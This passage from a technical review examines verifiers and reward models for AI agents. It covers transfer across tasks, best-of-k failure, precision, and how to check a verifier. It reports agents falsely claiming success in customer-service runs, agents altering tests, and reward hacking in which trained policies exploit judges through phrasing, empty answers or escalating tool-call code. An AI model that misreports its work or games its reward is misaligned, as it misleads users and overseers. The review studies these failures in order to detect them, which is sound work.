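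Training Precog-RM only on other benchmarks gave worse results than no training in every case. AgentRM transferred much better, even though it had no labelled attempts at the new tasks. However, it started from an 8-billion-parameter language model that already contained some information about mazes and to-do lists, whereas Precog-RM's small network was trained from scratch.

Precog-RM is poorly suited to best-of-k, because it needs at least one labelled success at the same task, and a system that has one could return it. It makes more sense in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts the same tasks repeatedly. Gill and colleagues used it while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on *τ²*-bench's retail tasks. When Precog-RM predicted the outcome with high confidence, they stopped the run and used the prediction as the run's reward. Without training, the agent solved 20.8% of the test tasks.

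| Training method | Compute saved (%) | Success after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | – | 35.0 |
| Cautious stopping | 10.1 | 35.6 |
| More stopping, with labelled runs collected in advance | 47.3 | 31.9 |
| Most stopping, with labelled runs collected in advance | 63.0 | 28.3 |

The paper's headline result is the 47.3% saving, with a success rate within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. But that version kept only 78% of the improvement from training, and the saving doesn't count the 16 runs per task collected beforehand with a larger model. The cautious version saved less but showed no visible loss in performance.

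Gill and colleagues left out tasks where the first ten attempts all had the same outcome, so the AUCs don't cover tasks an agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Precog-RM can't score those tasks until it has examples of both a success and a failure.

### From single-turn maths to agents

No published study seems to have used an outcome verifier trained on maths answers, like V-STaR's, to choose among an agent's complete runs. The closest test, *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), uses step verifiers. It contains 984 points in tool-use tasks where a verifier reads the history and chooses between a right action and a plausible wrong one. Three verifiers built for maths averaged 50.8% to 52.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-8B without further training scored 53.7%, and GPT-5 scored 74.4%. A verifier for web browsing scored 49.2%, so training on multi-turn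 tasks wasn't enough either.

A verifier can't learn a particular tool's rules from maths. Suppose a user wants some files copied to a folder, but the copy tool accepts only names in the current directory. The agent has to change directory first. Copying the files directly by their paths is wrong here, though it would work on an ordinary command line. The verifier has to get this rule from the tool's description or from labelled attempts.

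Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on part of the data from two of their four source benchmarks. The table shows its average accuracy (%) on those two benchmarks and on the other two.

| Training | Two benchmarks used in training | Two benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the right choice | 62.7 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning and the right choice | 70.4 | 56.0 |
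| Reinforcement learning | 78.2 | 79.0 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning made the model worse on the held-out benchmarks, while reinforcement learning improved it on all four. The training method may therefore matter as much for transfer as the training data, though this evidence comes from a single small model.

General reward models, which mostly learn from ordinary text replies, carry over somewhat better. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had six such models choose the better of two complete tool-use trajectories. The models were right 52.8% to 69.2% of the time, and the best prompted language model was right 70.0% of the time. On recovery from explicit errors, the best reward model (75.4%) was about as accurate as the best prompted judge (74.9%). The reward models were close to chance at recognising a proper refusal of a harmful request. Accuracy also fell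 on long inputs, and above 32,000 tokens several of the judges tested did worse than guessing. The reward models learned from preferences, so this too is an indirect test of the V-STaR recipe.

Verifiers may transfer poorly partly because agents make mistakes and then fix them. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on error-free histories to recognise correct steps from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations. The classifiers did much worse when an earlier step was wrong. When they had to distinguish steps that repaired a mistake from steps that continued it, they scored at or below chance, apparently because the activations reflected whether a step fitted the history. Verifiers that read text may not have this weakness, but training one only on error-free solutions would give it few examples of repairs.

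Multi-turn training data doesn't always teach a verifier to judge a whole conversation. *MUSIC* (2025) points out that the two conversations in a preference pair often differ only in their last turn, so a verifier trained on them learns little about the earlier turns.

Transfer in the other direction also looks weak. When AgentRM chose among five solutions, accuracy went from 81.1% to 79.1% on GSM8K, from 48.4% to 49.2% on MATH-500 and from 13.3% to 13.9% on programming contest problems. These changes are about what one would expect from a verifier with no useful knowledge of maths. Xia and colleagues conclude that AgentRM had learned reasoning skills common to all these tasks, but a verifier with such skills should have raised the scores.

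### What to keep and what to train again

A team that replaces its agent can often keep its verifier, especially if the training data came from several models. It should still test the verifier on labelled attempts by the new agent, separately for each kind of task, because an average can hide a failure like the one on tool queries. For a new kind of task, it is safer to assume the verifier needs new labelled attempts, although Scout helped a little on science tasks without them.

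The new training doesn't have to start from scratch or produce a separate verifier for each task. AgentRM achieved over half of its average gain with about 4,000 labelled states, and its general version beat the single-task versions in most tests. Precog-RM trained on all three benchmarks came within 0.015 AUC of the specialised versions, so adding a new kind of task to the existing data seems to reduce performance on the old ones only slightly.

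## How does selection by a verifier fail, and how can it be detected?

Best-of-k returns only the attempt with the highest score, so a single wrong attempt that the verifier badly overrates can be chosen over every correct one. A larger pool is more likely to contain such an attempt, so the success rate can fall as k grows, even though the pool contains more correct attempts.

### When more candidates hurt

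Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct and 69% are wrong in ways the verifier recognises. The last 1% are wrong but score higher than any correct attempt. The verifier succeeds if the pool contains a correct attempt and none of that 1%, so

best-of-k = 0.99ᵏ − 0.69ᵏ

| Candidates | Best-of-k (%) | Pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 88.0 | 97.2 |
| 20 | 81.7 | 99.9 |
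| 100 | 36.6 | 100.0 |

This verifier misjudges only one attempt in a hundred, but selection works best with about ten candidates and gets steadily worse as more are added. Iyengar proves more generally that, as the pool grows, the success rate on a task approaches the share of attempts at the very top of the verifier's score range that are correct. In the example that share is zero, so the success rate falls toward zero.

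In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter verifier rose until it had about 400 solutions per problem to choose from, then fell. They suspected that searching through so many solutions turned up some that fooled the verifier. The decline can come much sooner for coding agents. With verifiers that Shum and colleagues trained on little data, it came within 32 candidates.

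*SkillTV-Bench* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested untrained judges on 203 finished agent runs from 14 tasks in areas such as finance, robotics and software. Each judge marked runs as passed or failed, and the system returned a random run from those the judge had passed.

| Judge | Success with 1 attempt (%) | Success with 10 attempts (%) | Best number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 9 |
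| Majority of three models | 22.9 | 31.3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, able to inspect files | 22.9 | 33.9 | 5 |
| The same, with a refined inspection guide | 22.9 | 45.5 | 10 |

The judges passed too many failed runs. A single overrated run can't explain these results, because the pick was random among all the runs a judge had passed. The reported precision and recall imply that 47 of the 203 runs (23.2%) had succeeded. Only 21.6% of the runs that GPT-5.2 passed had succeeded, so a run it passed was slightly less likely to be a success than one chosen at random from all 203. The inspection guide, which a model had revised using the judge's mistakes on other tasks, helped mainly by reducing wrongly passed runs from 105 to 71.

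The declines after five attempts are weaker evidence. Each figure for ten attempts comes from 112 picks, so its standard error is about four points, and the difference between 22.9% and 22.3% is less than one pick.

### When correct attempts are rare

How far to trust a verifier's approval depends on how often the agent succeeds. If a share p of attempts is correct, and the verifier accepts a share t of the correct attempts and a share f of the wrong ones, then the share of accepted attempts that are correct is

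precision = t·p / [ t·p + f·(1 − p) ]

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones.

| Correct attempts | Accepted attempts that are correct (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90 |
| 1 in 5 | 69 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 |

The verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones in every row. When one attempt in twenty is correct, 1,000 attempts include 50 correct ones, of which it accepts 45, and 950 wrong ones, of which it accepts 95. To get back to 90% precision, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong attempts.

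Drawing more attempts doesn't solve this if the system picks at random among the accepted ones. By Iyengar's formula, this verifier would succeed 31% of the time with 20 attempts and 32% with 100, while pass@k rises from 64% to 99%. Picking the highest-scoring attempt can do better, but only if the highest-scoring attempts are correct more often than accepted attempts in general.

Real data show a similar pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had experts recheck maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of them on problems where a solution was accepted within two attempts, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language-model judges found at most about half as many bad solutions as the experts did, so a second model is a poor substitute for human checking here.

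Repeating the check and taking a majority vote can also lower precision. Suppose the verifier accepts each correct attempt 80% of the time. Of the wrong attempts, 30% are deceptive, and the verifier accepts each of these 60% of the time. It accepts each of the other wrong attempts 2% of the time. If half of all attempts are correct, a single check has a precision of 80%. A majority vote over very many checks would accept every correct attempt and every deceptive one, and precision would fall to 77%. Iyengar found that repeated judging lowered the attainable precision in this way on MATH-500 but not on the GPQA science questions.

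Sometimes it's better to return no answer. If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, returning answers the verifier accepts is worthwhile only when more than 10/11 of them, or 91%, are right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that at this ratio, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model tested. Even when the compute used for sampling was ignored, it was never more than three. Those models are out of date, but the same calculation applies to an agent that handles refunds.

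### The agent's own account

A verifier that reads a whole trajectory also reads what the agent wrote about its work. Jain and colleagues tested how much their R2E-Gym verifier relied on the agent's comments by training versions of it with parts of the input removed.

| Verifier's input | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-26 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final patch and whole trajectory | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| The same, without the agent's thoughts | 68.8 | 41.4 |
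| Final patch only | 68.0 | 37.6 |

They also measured which passages the verifier gave the most attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) when it wrongly answered YES for a failed repair. The top two were both the agent's own claims. In one, the agent listed what it had done, including reproducing the bug and handling edge cases, and in the other it said the fix worked.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies more on the agent's thoughts than on the final code, but their results support a weaker claim. Removing the thoughts reduced performance by only 1.4 points, or seven issues out of 500, while removing the rest of the trajectory as well reduced it by another 3.8. Most of the trajectory's benefit therefore came from the actions and their results, which are legitimate evidence. No version left out the patch, so the experiment can't compare the patch's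 effect with that of the thoughts. The attention analysis covers a single failed run, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage changed the score. A more direct test would be to rewrite the agent's claims while keeping the code and test results fixed, then check whether the score changes.

Agents often claim success they didn't achieve. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer service conversations from *τ²*-bench. In nearly half of the airline and retail failures, the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed the request. The rate was only 3% in phone support, possibly because the simulated customer can check the phone, but it's hard to tell from one such domain. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

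Prompted judges were bad at catching false claims of success. Across five models and several prompts, the best AUC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges also consistently rated false successes as more complete than failures the agent admitted. If every candidate conversation had failed, such a judge would tend to choose one where the agent falsely claimed success over one where it admitted it couldn't help. The success rate would be zero either way, but the false claim would leave the customer worse off.

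A simple word-count classifier trained on labelled runs had an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But its AUC fell to about 0.7 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts changed. A verifier trained on outcomes can therefore still depend on wording, which an agent can change much more easily than it can fix its work.

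### Equal gains in selection, opposite results in training

A verifier's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that were almost equally useful for selection, with A raising the success rate by 4.7 points and B by 4.5. When the scores were used as rewards, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A had an AUC 0.095 higher than B's and about a third of its calibration error.

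Training needs more accurate scores than selection does, because every score affects the agent, while selection uses only the highest. The next table shows four attempts at one issue. Only the first is correct, and both verifiers give it the top score. The advantages follow the GRPO formula, and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

| Attempt | First verifier: score | Advantage | Second verifier: score | Advantage |
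|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.9 | +1.73 | 0.9 | +0.78 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.47 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0.1 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.72 |

Best-of-4 is perfect for both. But training with the second verifier would reinforce two wrong attempts along with the correct one.

It isn't clear which property of B caused the collapse. Shum and colleagues trained both verifiers on 20,000 trajectories, but A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from one other agent and one collection. They argue that poor calibration distorts training, which is true if the score itself is the reward. But when training compares attempts within a group, adding 0.2 to every score changes nothing. B's poorer ranking therefore seems a more likely cause than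 scores that were uniformly too high or too low.

Shum and colleagues also trained agents with a third verifier, which selected about as well as SWE-RM but had a lower AUC and worse calibration. The table gives the success rates after training, in per cent.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
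| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

SWE-RM did as well as the tests on these benchmarks, and combining the two worked best. On SWE-bench Verified, the combination reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

### When the agent learns to exploit the verifier

Selection can only find mistakes that the agent already makes. If one attempt in a thousand exploits a weakness in the verifier, a pool of 16 will contain such an attempt only 1.6% of the time. Training, by contrast, makes each exploit that earns a high reward more likely, so a rare exploit can become common. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, therefore also requires that any verifier used as a reward have no wrongly scored inputs that a search could reach.

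The survey by Gupta and Joshi supports this distinction between errors an agent can learn to trigger and errors it can't. In one experiment they describe, researchers flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

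Many superficial features can trigger a learned verifier to accept a wrong answer. In one case from the survey, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. In another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. The verifier's design may also matter. In one study, verifiers that write out their checks were fooled by simple text patterns up to 78% of the time, while classifiers were resistant.

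Most of these examples are single-turn, and Gupta and Joshi write that nobody has yet studied verification for agents in training. But there are early examples, including the collapse with verifier B and one reported in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use everyday apps. Gaia2's verifier includes a language-model judge, and during reinforcement learning an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls until the judge wrongly approved them. Adding a check on output style stopped this exploit.

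A more accurate verifier delays reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions against one of two judges and measured progress with a separate panel. With GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel 76% to 82% of the time, the panel score peaked at 0.293 at step 200. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time, the score was 0.316 and still rising at the last checkpoint. The panel still rejected some of the improvements that the stronger judge rewarded.

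The verifier's own scores can't reveal this. If it accepts a share p of the attempts, and a share q of those are exploits, then the true success rate is

p · (1 − q)

If p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the training reward nearly doubles but true success falls from 35% to 27%. In the experiments of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), true success fell throughout training when q started at 0.5. When q started at 0.3, true success rose and then fell, and when q started at 0.1, true success rose throughout the experiment.

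### How to check a verifier

The easiest check is to plot best-of-k, pass@k and the random-pick rate together, up to the largest k that the system will use. One labelled pool of attempts is enough to estimate all three. If best-of-k levels off while pass@k keeps rising, the extra attempts are wasted. If best-of-k falls, the verifier is overrating some wrong attempts, and a smaller k would work better. The end of the curve is less reliable because when k is close to the pool size, nearly every draw contains the same few top-scored attempts.

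AUC should be measured within each task, because the verifier only chooses among attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 across all attempts but 0.75 within tasks.

To calculate calibration error, Shum and colleagues sort attempts into ten bands by score and take

calibration error = Σ (share of attempts in the band) × |success rate − average score|

Suppose 60% of attempts score about 0.9 but only 70% of them succeed, while the other 40% score about 0.2 and 20% succeed. The calibration error, which is the weighted average gap between score and success rate, is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. This average can hide the errors that matter most for selection. With 32 candidates, the chosen attempt usually comes from the top few per cent of scores, so the success rate there should be measured separately. For a verifier used to decide when to call in a person,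 the scores near the handover threshold matter more.

Evaluations should also break results down by trajectory length, first to find runs too long for the verifier to process, then to check whether it can distinguish correct from incorrect runs of similar length. If the AUC is 0.75 overall but close to 0.5 within every length band, the verifier has mostly learned to measure length.

None of these numbers shows why the verifier was wrong, so it helps to read the failed attempts it scored highest. Fifty may be enough to reveal a common cause, such as a false claim of success or a test that the agent altered. Some will be good attempts that the tests wrongly marked as failures. Some of the highest-scored successes are worth reading too, because a run can count as solved and still have done harm.

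A verifier used as a reward needs these checks throughout training, on the agent's latest attempts. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one, so accuracy measured before training can soon be out of date. They recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of success alongside the reward. For a coding agent, that measure could be the pass rate on hidden tests that never contribute to the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the pass rate falls, the agent is learning to exploit the verifier, and training should stop or return to an earlier checkpoint.
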